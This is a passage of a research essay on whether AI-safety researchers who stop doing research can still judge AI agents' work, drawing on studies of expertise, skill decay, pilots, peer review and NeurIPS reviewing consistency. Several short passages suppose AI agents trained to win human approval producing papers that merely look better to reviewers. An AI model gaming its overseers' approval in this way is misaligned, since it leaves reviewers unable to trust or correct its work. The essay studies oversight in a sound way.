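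| Who answered | Marks from four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

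The specialists gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave their colleagues, and far more than they gave physicists from neighbouring fields. The two social scientists with no background in the subject could hardly distinguish the groups. This suggests that an outsider would be a poor reviewer, although two people are a very small sample.

Collins's own marking is the most relevant part for lapsed reviewers. He gave the physicists 23 points and himself 28. When he investigated, he found that he had marked two answers too low because he was out of touch, and a third through carelessness. One question asked what kinds of noise a detector could avoid by being underground. Collins marked sound answers as mistaken because he thought the main benefit was escaping changes in air density caused by wind. He had been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since found this effect to be small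 and become more concerned about tiny seismic ripples in the ground.

He estimated that up-to-date knowledge would have raised the physicists' score by about two points, a modest loss after years at a distance. He also thought that a short conversation could have corrected most of his technical mistakes. His sense of whom to take seriously was much harder to recover. Of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days after a possible detection in 2015, he roughly knew 20. He guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

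These tests cannot show how quickly a former researcher's judgement would fade, because they come from one man who tested himself and was never a practitioner. But they show that someone can give good answers while misjudging other people's, and that losing contact with a field can cause such misjudgement even without any loss of research practice.

### Objections from Dreyfus and Selinger

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies, denied that people could fully understand a practice they had never taken part in. According to Collins, this implied that sports coaches were no good unless they had played at the highest level. Collins replied that complex societies depend on people understanding jobs they don't do. He also cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but fluent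 in conversation. Collins and Evans later conceded that Sacks's account was not reliable evidence for their theory, because he had written it for another purpose.

In the four-part exchange *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger argued that Collins had misread such evidence and that the body matters when a person first learns a language. Collins admitted that he had shown less than he thought about the body's irrelevance, but maintained that very little of a body is needed. He wanted to know how much the ability to join a community declines as the body becomes more limited. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point, but that Collins still overlooked the role of bodily engagement in full understanding.

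Much of this dispute is about whether a being with almost no body could learn to talk, which hardly matters for former researchers. Dreyfus's claim that doing adds something conversation cannot supply is more relevant to them, but it is hard to test because people who do more of the work usually also talk more with others who do it. Collins and Evans raise this problem in response to Ribeiro's finding that people with deeper practical involvement understood more. Some of the sport experiments in the next section come closer to separating the effects of doing from those of watching.

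In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) objected instead that Collins had stretched the idea until it put activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators on the same level, which could make it less useful. Collins and Evans later similarly warned of an "interactional expertise lite" that anyone with strong views might claim. They suggest asking how long a person has spent talking with a field's core specialists. By that standard, a manager who only reads summaries of alignment research would not qualify.

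### Talking with AI researchers instead

Interactional expertise requires someone else to do the work. Collins and Evans call it "parasitical" because they expect a person's command of the language to weaken or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners. They say this idea still needs testing, but it fits what happened to Collins.

On this theory, alignment researchers who stop doing research would probably still be able to judge it, as long as some of their colleagues remain active. They would start with an advantage over Collins because they have done the work themselves, and they could keep up by talking with people who still do it. A fairly small group of active researchers might be enough to keep many reviewers current. If those researchers stopped too, the reviewers would have only one another to talk to, and could all go on applying ideas that the field had abandoned.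 As an example of what outdated expertise can do, Collins and Evans cite two eminent scientists, Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, who contributed to South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women.

The reviewers could also talk with the AI agents. An agent that designs experiments and sees the results is in some sense doing the research, and it can answer questions at any hour. Collins has long doubted that machines can be full members of a community. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) claimed that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, unless someone found a way to embed it in social life. Collins and Thorne argue that language models learn from written sources, while scientists at the frontier decide what to take seriously largely through spoken conversation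 in closed groups. They think machines could contribute more readily to fields such as molecular biology, where they believe experts agree so completely on procedures that research consists of solving set puzzles.

The argument about spoken conversation gets weaker as agents take over the research. Agents would then discuss frontier research among themselves, probably in writing, and people would be the outsiders trying to learn the language. They might learn it through long immersion, as Collins did. Collins and Thorne say that unforeseeable developments in AI could undermine their arguments.

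A bigger problem is that talking with agents could keep reviewers fluent without keeping them independent. Collins's tests measured how closely he matched the physicists, which is a good sign of understanding if the physicists are right. If the agents shared a mistaken assumption, a reviewer who had learned the field from them would probably share it too. Human communities can mislead their members in the same way, but an agent explaining an experiment might be a copy of the one that ran it, and its developer might have trained both to win human approval. Collins (2020) also considers trust essential to the development of knowledge, and sees no way at present to make a machine trustworthy. Agents could still teach reviewers a great deal about new methods, especially if the reviewers could check some of it by running an experiment themselves.

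### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions very quickly. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which something about a situation brings a stored pattern to mind, and they set two conditions for developing it. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but long-term political forecasting does not.

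Their examples support Leike's claim in one respect. Few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone recognises "sky" as correct. Weaker chess players can also follow a champion's idea that they would not have found themselves. Yet people often skip even an easy check. Students were told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then asked what the ball costs. About half of those tested at top American universities, and about 90 percent at some less selective ones, wrongly said ten cents, although adding up the prices would have shown them the mistake.

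Neither condition requires experts to produce what they judge. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges and grain inspectors. So someone who only reviews research could in principle become very good at reviewing it.

Some kinds of research give reviewers more reliable cues than others. Leaked test data or a weak baseline may leave signs that a reviewer can learn to recognise, at least until a new model starts making different mistakes. But there may be no reliable cues to whether an argument about a future AI system is correct. A reviewer could therefore be excellent at the first kind of judgement and poor at the second. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at detecting signs of fraud.

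Lack of feedback is a greater difficulty. Researchers who misread a training curve may find out the same day, when the next run fails. A reviewer who accepts a flawed paper may never find out, and rejected papers may get no follow-up. Active researchers also get little feedback on their reviews, but they regularly learn whether they were right about their own experiments.

Sometimes feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it, without washing his hands, and so infected them. Reviewers could also influence the evidence for their own skill, because agents trained on their approval would write papers that looked better and better to them. The reviewers might then conclude that they were doing a good job.

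Kahneman and Klein explain how intuition develops, but say much less about how long it lasts once practice stops. A former researcher could retain sound intuitions for years if the field changed slowly, but in a fast-changing field those intuitions could become wrong even if the researcher forgot nothing. The researcher's confidence would be a poor guide to whether this had happened, because people cannot reliably tell their good intuitions from their bad ones. Collins was confident that the physicists were wrong about the underground detector, and learned he was mistaken only after many inquiries.

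## Experiments on performers, observers and people out of practice

Collins and Dreyfus disagreed about whether people can judge an activity well if they watch and discuss it but never do it. Sport allows a fairly clean test. Basketball, for example, has both professional players and professional observers, and nobody disputes whether a shot went in.

### Players, coaches and journalists

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten professional players from the Italian league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each film stopped at one of ten points, the earliest 426 milliseconds into the shot and the latest when the ball was very close to the basket. The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds. After each clip,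 participants answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". Half the shots went in.

| | Players | Coaches and journalists | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| Wrong | 3.8% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| "I don't know" | 29.5% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Length of film after which correct answers outnumbered "I don't know" | 568 ms | 710 ms | 781 ms |

The players gave more correct than uncertain answers well before the ball left the shooter's hand, which suggests that they were reading the shooter's body. The students mostly waited to see the ball in flight. The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week but were hardly more accurate than the students. They chose "in" or "out" more often than the students did, but when they chose, they were right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the students and 95 percent for the players. The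 difference in wrong answers between the watchers and the students was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that watching makes people worse, though watching may have increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

The coaches are the closest match to reviewers who have stopped doing research, because they had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. Aglioti and colleagues combined the coaches' answers with the journalists', so the coaches' accuracy can only be guessed from the combined score. The group averaged 44 percent correct, whereas it would have averaged about 54 percent if the coaches had matched the professionals and the journalists had matched the students. The coaches may have lost much of their ability to predict a shot's outcome, or they may never have played well enough to have it. The study had only five coaches, and the coaches and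 journalists were about nine years older than the players.

In a second experiment, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to participants' brains and measured how strongly their hand and forearm muscles responded while they watched. Only the players' hand muscles responded more to misses than to successful shots, and only as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the shooter's posture differed between misses and successful shots only in the angle of the little finger. This supports Dreyfus's view that doing adds something that watching does not, at least for judging movements.

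Playing helped people judge a shot early, but the players were no longer significantly more accurate than the watchers once the film ran almost to the basket. Even when an alignment paper reports a clear result, a reviewer may still have to judge whether it would hold for a more capable model, which is more like judging a shot early.

Other researchers have found a smaller advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes. The players did better only when they could see the ball falling towards the basket. This makes it doubtful that ordinary players can predict a shot's result from the shooter's body, but it doesn't directly contradict the Italian result, because these players were not professionals and the experiment had no expert watchers.

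The players in that experiment were also better than non-athletes at predicting shots that went in, but not misses. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* cites several earlier experiments with the same pattern, including one in which expert players were worse than novices at predicting their own misses. A bias towards expecting success would explain this, since someone who says "in" too often will be right about more of the shots that go in and wrong about more of the misses. Active researchers might have a similar bias towards the kind of work they do themselves. If so, they would be good at recognising sound papers but catch fewer of the flawed ones than their experience suggests.

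### Gymnastics judges

Gymnastics judging resembles peer review more closely because judges score a finished performance against written rules. In 2012, the sport scientist Alexandra Pizzera asked 58 judges to rate films of 31 gymnasts performing one skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill rated it more accurately than those who could not.

According to *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, which discusses several such experiments, Pizzera used a questionnaire to find out which judges could perform the skill, and the judges took the test online whenever it suited them. Judges who can do a difficult beam skill may also be younger than the others or have had better coaching. Those who could not do it may have included former gymnasts as well as people who had never learned it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a judge has to stay in practice.

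Six years later, Pizzera and two colleagues tested 35 judges on films of vaults and got a different result. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but judges who could perform the vault were no more accurate than those who could not. Performing the vault did seem to affect where judges looked. According to *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, judges with experience of the vault looked more often at the gymnast's legs, while those with a higher licence looked more at the head and arms. The same review describes an older experiment in which four experienced judges made about 12 errors and three less experienced ones made about 21. With only seven judges, the difference was not statistically significant.

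The gymnastics results give more support to the idea that practice at judging improves judgement than to the idea that practice at performing does. Gymnastics judges earn higher licences partly by learning what to look for, and full-time reviewers of research could perhaps learn this too. Judges on a panel also score the same routine and can compare their scores, which most reviewers can't do.

### How fast skills fade

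None of these experiments followed people after they stopped practising. Psychologists have studied skill loss since the early twentieth century, mostly by teaching people a skill and testing them again after a break. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many such experiments, express the loss in standard deviations. After a loss of one standard deviation, an average performer scores at a level that about 84 percent of people exceeded at the end of training.

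*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises two earlier meta-analyses. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in 1998, and found almost no skill loss within a day but more than one standard deviation after a year. A narrower 2013 analysis by Wang and colleagues covered only workplace-relevant skills and breaks of up to 180 days. The losses varied with the type of task.

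| Type of task or measure | Change in Arthur and colleagues | Change in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly cognitive | −1.15 | −0.35 |
| Mainly physical | −0.75 | +0.23 |
| Scored on accuracy | −1.02 | not reported |
| Scored on speed | −0.33 | not reported |
| Continuous, such as tracking a target | −1.04 | −0.30 |
| With a fixed sequence of steps | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| Artificial laboratory task | −0.98 | not applicable |
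| Natural task | −0.93 | not applicable |

The analysis by Arthur and colleagues looks discouraging for reviewers, because reviewing research is cognitive work in which accuracy matters. However, their cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with understanding an experiment. About half of their results came from breaks of a week or less, and only 2 percent from breaks of more than a year. The two analyses also disagree about whether people retain continuous tasks better than tasks with fixed steps. Tatel suspects the difference matters less than psychologists once thought, because real jobs usually involve both.

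Tatel and Phillip Ackerman later published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covered only skills that involve movement, such as performing surgery, shooting a ball or operating a vehicle. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. On average, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

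If this difference carried over to research, the detection rate of reviewers who had stopped doing research would fall more than their speed. But the experiments that measured speed often used different tasks from those that measured accuracy, and in Tatel's dissertation the monthly rates for speed and accuracy were not significantly different. People can also give up speed for accuracy by working more carefully after a break.

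In Tatel's other comparisons, people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and there was some evidence that they retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Occasional chances to use a skill during the break slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, which would offset most of the average loss. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a reviewer who runs an experiment every few months might keep much more skill than one who runs none.

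Someone with ten years of research experience should also forget more slowly than someone who has just finished a training course. Tatel points out that few trainees practise until a skill becomes automatic. Lost skills come back quickly, too. In 1913, the psychologist Hill and his colleagues reported learning to type through five months of daily practice. Hill tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Early experiments of this kind found that people performed worse at first but relearned a skill in much less time than they had taken to learn it. A lab could therefore probably retrain lapsed reviewers faster than it could train new ones, if it knew they needed retraining and still had something for them to practise on.

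### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Most of the people in these meta-analyses had stopped using a skill altogether. Airline pilots are closer to reviewers of AI research, because they still supervise work that a computer now does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. The researchers tested hand control (reading the instruments and keeping the aircraft on its assigned course, height and speed). They also tested the mental side of flying, including keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising faulty instruments.

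The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only 2 of the 16 reported ever practising with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. With both off, the 16 pilots strayed off course in 1 of 48 assignments and from their assigned height in 5 of 48 while approaching the airport area, which was not significantly worse than with the autopilot on. They had more trouble after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens quickly. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

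The pilots did worse at keeping track of their position without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had kept up. All but one could still tune the older radio navigation equipment, so they still remembered how it worked. But 7 of the 16 misplaced the point where they were supposed to abandon the landing, 3 descended below the minimum height, and 6 failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

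The pilots nearly always noticed when an instrument failed, but they had more trouble diagnosing the failure and responding to it. The researchers switched off the automatic warnings, then made the altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator and blocked the system that measures airspeed. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot said that something looked wrong. When the heading indicator was faulty, though, only 10 of the 16 pilots checked another instrument and only 9 diagnosed the problem. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Almost all the pilots diagnosed the airspeed failure, but 15 came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

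If the same is true of reviewers, a former researcher may still sense that a result looks odd but have more trouble working out why, or choosing the experiment that would settle it. That sense could be enough to reject a paper, but may not be enough to fix the research or persuade colleagues who want to accept the paper.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for their pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that measured such loss directly. Its participants learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. They retained hand control well but became significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. This supports Bainbridge's argument that monitoring does not preserve the knowledge an operator needs, although the participants had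 stopped flying and were not supervising a machine.

Supervising may help pilots keep their skills if they follow the work closely. During the simulated flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They may have lost more skill over the years, or they may just have paid less attention that day. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Reviewers who practised on a fixed set of flawed papers might be just as unprepared when an AI agent made a new kind of mistake.

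Doctors performing a colonoscopy, like reviewers of research, look for something wrong. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI that marks possible growths on the video during the procedure. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The doctors were very experienced, so the result suggests that relying on AI could weaken even well-established skill at detection. But the researchers did not randomly assign centres to use AI, and they compared different patients before and after, so a change in workload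 or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off.

### Recognising outlasts recalling

Memory research suggests why a person might still be able to check work after losing the ability to produce it. People have to produce the answer themselves in a recall test, but only pick it from several options in a recognition test. Bahrick's *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984) used both kinds of test to measure how much Spanish 733 people remembered up to 50 years after learning it at school. Few had used it much since. Their scores fell for three to six years, then stayed about the same for up to 30 years before declining again. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted the "permastore". People who had studied more Spanish or earned higher grades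 retained more.

Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, note that Bahrick's participants did better on recognition tests than recall tests. An earlier experiment by Bahrick and two colleagues, which tested 392 people on the names and faces of their former classmates, showed a much clearer difference. Unaided recall of the names declined steadily from the start, but people still recognised names and faces with 90 percent accuracy 15 years after leaving school.

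Recognition also fades with time. Macmillan's *The forgetting curve for Spanish learned in school*, a textbook graph of Bahrick's data, shows that people who had finished their Spanish course three years earlier recognised much less vocabulary than people who had just finished. Those who had finished longer ago did only slightly worse than the three-year group. If reviewing skill followed the same pattern, most of a reviewer's decline would come in the first few years after they stopped doing research, when a lab would also have the least experience of how such reviewers perform.

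Conway and colleagues studied knowledge closer to that of a research reviewer. They tested 373 people who had taken the same cognitive psychology course at Britain's Open University between three months and about ten years earlier. On average, they recognised 71 percent of the concepts from the course, but could supply only 32 percent of the concepts missing from a sentence when given the first letter. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of recognition, because someone who knew nothing would get half of the recognition questions right by guessing. If people guessed whenever they did not know, a score of 71 percent would mean that they really recognised about 42 percent, which is still higher than 32 percent but by much less. The two tests also used different concepts.

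The participants also became much worse at telling real course material from invented terms such as "quadratic activation effect". Conway and colleagues measured this with d-prime, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the two apart and rises as they get better at it. It fell from 2.20 among the most recent students to 0.85 among those tested after the longest intervals. For someone with no bias towards either answer, this would mean a drop from about 86 percent correct to about 66 percent. So people can lose much of their ability to recognise material and still recognise it better than they recall it.

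Knowledge of research methods lasted better. Participants answered questions about statistics and experimental design, and scored about 75 percent whether they had finished the course three months or nine years earlier. The group tested after ten years did best. Students had learned this material partly by designing and running experiments, which was not true of most of the course. The result is encouraging for former researchers, although the questions were fairly basic. For one question, participants had to name the type of experiment that uses different people in each condition. A reviewer can know this term and still miss that the two groups in a paper differed before the experiment began.

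People tested after the longest intervals often underestimated how well they remembered the material. Collins, by contrast, was confident about out-of-date knowledge when he marked the physicists' answers. A reviewer who has stopped doing research might therefore hesitate over things that are still true and trust things that have changed.

### How the cost ratio can rise as reviewers get worse

In the earlier worked example, the ratio of producing time to checking time rose because producing slowed down more than checking. The memory experiments give a reason to expect this. A researcher starting from scratch has to recall which methods and controls to use, while a reviewer sees the ones someone else chose. But recognition fades too, so the reviewer may still catch fewer errors than before.

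The experiments suggest that people who stop doing research will still find checking it easier than producing it, at least for many years. Leike's claim about relative difficulty therefore probably holds even for reviewers who no longer do research. Most of the experiments counted correct answers rather than hours, so they do not establish how much either task would slow down in research.

Checking also requires recall, especially when the problem is something the paper leaves out. A reviewer who once knew a formula may recognise that a mistake in it looks wrong, but to notice a missing control experiment, the reviewer has to think of the control, just as the researcher should have done. The same is true of an alternative explanation that the paper does not mention. If recall fades faster than recognition, reviewers who have stopped doing research should get worse at finding omissions before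 they get much worse at finding visible errors. A checklist of standard controls would let them rely on recognition instead, but only for the controls on the list.

This could make a reviewer who has stopped doing research look better at reviewing than they are, because colleagues would see plenty of sensible comments on what a paper contains but wouldn't notice the absence of objections the reviewer would once have raised.

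### From free throws to research papers

The basketball experiments are probably the weakest guide to research. Players have well under a second to judge a shot and seem to draw on what their own bodies have learned, whereas a reviewer can spend hours on a paper and repeat the analysis. Some reviewing is still perceptual, such as seeing at a glance that a training curve has an odd shape. But people learn to read curves by looking at them, and reviewers see plenty. A reviewer who has stopped doing research no longer gets the experience of changing a setting and watching the curve respond.

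Memory experiments are relevant to a different part of the job, which is knowing the methods and what usually goes wrong with them. They probably understate how serious forgetting would be in alignment research, because its methods keep changing after a reviewer stops doing research, while Spanish verbs stay the same. On the other hand, Bahrick's participants had hardly used their Spanish, while reviewers would use their research knowledge every day.

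The pilots are the best match for reviewers who have stopped doing research. They were experts who still supervised the work, and they had the most trouble with the mental tasks that a computer had taken over. But a pilot has to keep flying while working out what is wrong, and the pilots in the simulator were doing by hand what the computer normally does. A reviewer who only has to judge the computer's work should find the task easier.

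In all of these experiments, the researchers also knew whether the ball went in, which words were Spanish and which instrument was faulty, so they could count mistakes. Reviewers of new research seldom have such an answer key, and neither does anyone assessing their reviews. An experimenter can create one by planting errors in a paper, then count how many each reviewer finds.

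## Records of peer review and of professional judges

Since the 1990s, editors of medical journals have planted errors in papers to see how many their reviewers catch. Organisers of a machine learning conference have had two committees review the same paper without knowing about each other. Most of the reviewers in these tests still worked in the fields they were judging, so the results show roughly how well reviewers do when they are still active in their fields.

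### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The 221 people who replied commented on an average of two. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the research. Making reviewers sign their reports or hiding who wrote the paper did not change the number of weaknesses they found.

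The journal then tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent about 600 *BMJ* reviewers three papers over roughly a year. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, and the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on appraising such trials, a second received exercises to do at home, and a third got no training. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

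| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Paper 1, before training | Paper 2, two to three months after training | Paper 3, about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| No training | similar in all groups | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | similar in all groups | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Exercises at home | similar in all groups | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The trained reviewers found almost one more error than the others on the second paper. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Even the best group missed more than five of the nine major errors in each paper.

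In one respect, these averages make the reviewers look worse than they were. An editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper, and some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 76 percent of the untrained reviewers and 92 percent of those who had done the exercises recommended rejection. A reviewer can therefore miss most of the errors in a very bad paper and still be right to recommend rejecting it.

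A paper with only one serious error is more likely to get past reviewers. If reviewers found every kind of error as often as they found the average one in the first *BMJ* paper, a single reviewer would catch it about 29 percent of the time, and three reviewers who missed errors independently would catch it about 64 percent of the time. But some errors were easier to find than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors in how a paper described the context of the study, so adding reviewers might not help much with those.

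The trials also tested reviewers only on bad papers, so the results do not show how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound one. This matters because the training made reviewers harsher.

AI systems now do fairly well on similar tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, although Litvak did not count false alarms. The *BMJ* reviewers read papers from a different field with different errors, so the scores are not directly comparable. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The memory experiments suggest that lapsed reviewers may also have trouble with omissions. If so, an AI assistant would be least useful for the errors these reviewers most need help finding.

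Other attempts to train reviewers have also had little success. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Houry, Green and Callaham found in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012) that pairing newcomers with skilled senior reviewers for their first three papers did not improve the newcomers' later reviews. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews. An occasional one-day refresher course therefore looks like a weak way to maintain former researchers' skills. It might work better for them than for the *BMJ* reviewers, since people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learn it, but none of these trials tested that.

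### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, is a closer match to alignment research. Leike cited it as evidence for his claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He noted that reviewing committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, even though reviewing takes far less time than writing, and called this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

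The figure comes from an experiment at the 2021 conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues chose 10 percent of the submitted papers at random and gave each to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed about 203 (23 percent) of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

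Committees that reject most papers will agree fairly often even if they decide by rolling dice. Suppose each accepts a quarter of the papers at random. Both will accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 percent, and both will reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25 percent. They will therefore agree 62.5 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

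kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. With an acceptance rate of a quarter, chance predicts 62.5 percent agreement, so Leike's 77 percent gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.39.

The committees in the experiment accepted an average of 22.7 percent of submissions, a little below the 25.6 percent that NeurIPS as a whole accepted in 2021. Using the lower rate raises chance agreement to 64.9 percent and lowers kappa to about 0.34. The 77 percent also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreements even though no committee made a final decision on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these out, which raises the disagreement rate to 26.6 percent and lowers kappa to about 0.31.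 Leaving them out may understate agreement, because authors tend to withdraw papers that both committees would have rejected.

| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, assuming a quarter accepted | 77.0% | 62.5% | 0.39 |
| 2021, actual acceptance rate | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
| 2021, without withdrawn papers | 73.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |
| 2014 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 |
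| 2021, choice of papers to highlight | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |

The 2014 conference ran the first version of the experiment, with 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

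The last row of the table concerns Leike's other figure, which he gave as 94 percent agreement between committees on papers rated as orals or spotlights, the small group that the conference picks out for special attention. Chance would produce almost exactly the same agreement, because both committees leave nearly every paper out of the group. One set of committees highlighted 29 papers and the other highlighted 25, with only three in common. Each set rejected 13 of the papers that the other highlighted.

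Leike also compared the 77 percent with the agreement between people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers, which he put at 70 to 80 percent. If those raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree about 50 percent of the time by chance, and their kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.6. That would be higher than the kappa for the NeurIPS committees.

His main point still holds in a weaker form. The committees did better than chance with far less work than the papers took to write, so their reviews contained some information. Agreement was also low partly because it is hard to choose a cutoff among similar papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of disputed papers what had happened, and 48 percent of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Disagreement falls from 23 to 16 percent after accounting for the committees' notes on which decisions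 were close.

In some other disputes, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, so the conference eventually rejected them. Serious problems got past a whole committee at a leading conference, even though the reviewers were current researchers and each paper usually had four of them.

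Little seems to have changed since. Huang used public scores from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed about the same paper. The estimates range from 20 to 25 percent, with no clear trend. They are probably somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9 percent for four-person committees, compared with the 26.6 percent from NeurIPS.

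### Agreement and correctness

Two committees could agree on everything and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that accept papers based on their number of references, which would make the decisions consistent but worthless. They also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because a good but unusual paper that one committee rejects may be accepted by the next.

High agreement among reviewers who have stopped doing research would be poor evidence of their skill. If they all stopped at the same time, they might agree more than active researchers do simply because their knowledge is out of date in the same way.

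Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure correctness by counting citations to the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

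If the same is true of alignment research, that is fairly good news for a plan that relies on people to reject bad work. But citations measure influence rather than soundness, and a paper with a serious error can be influential. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores than all submissions did, which tends to weaken any correlation.

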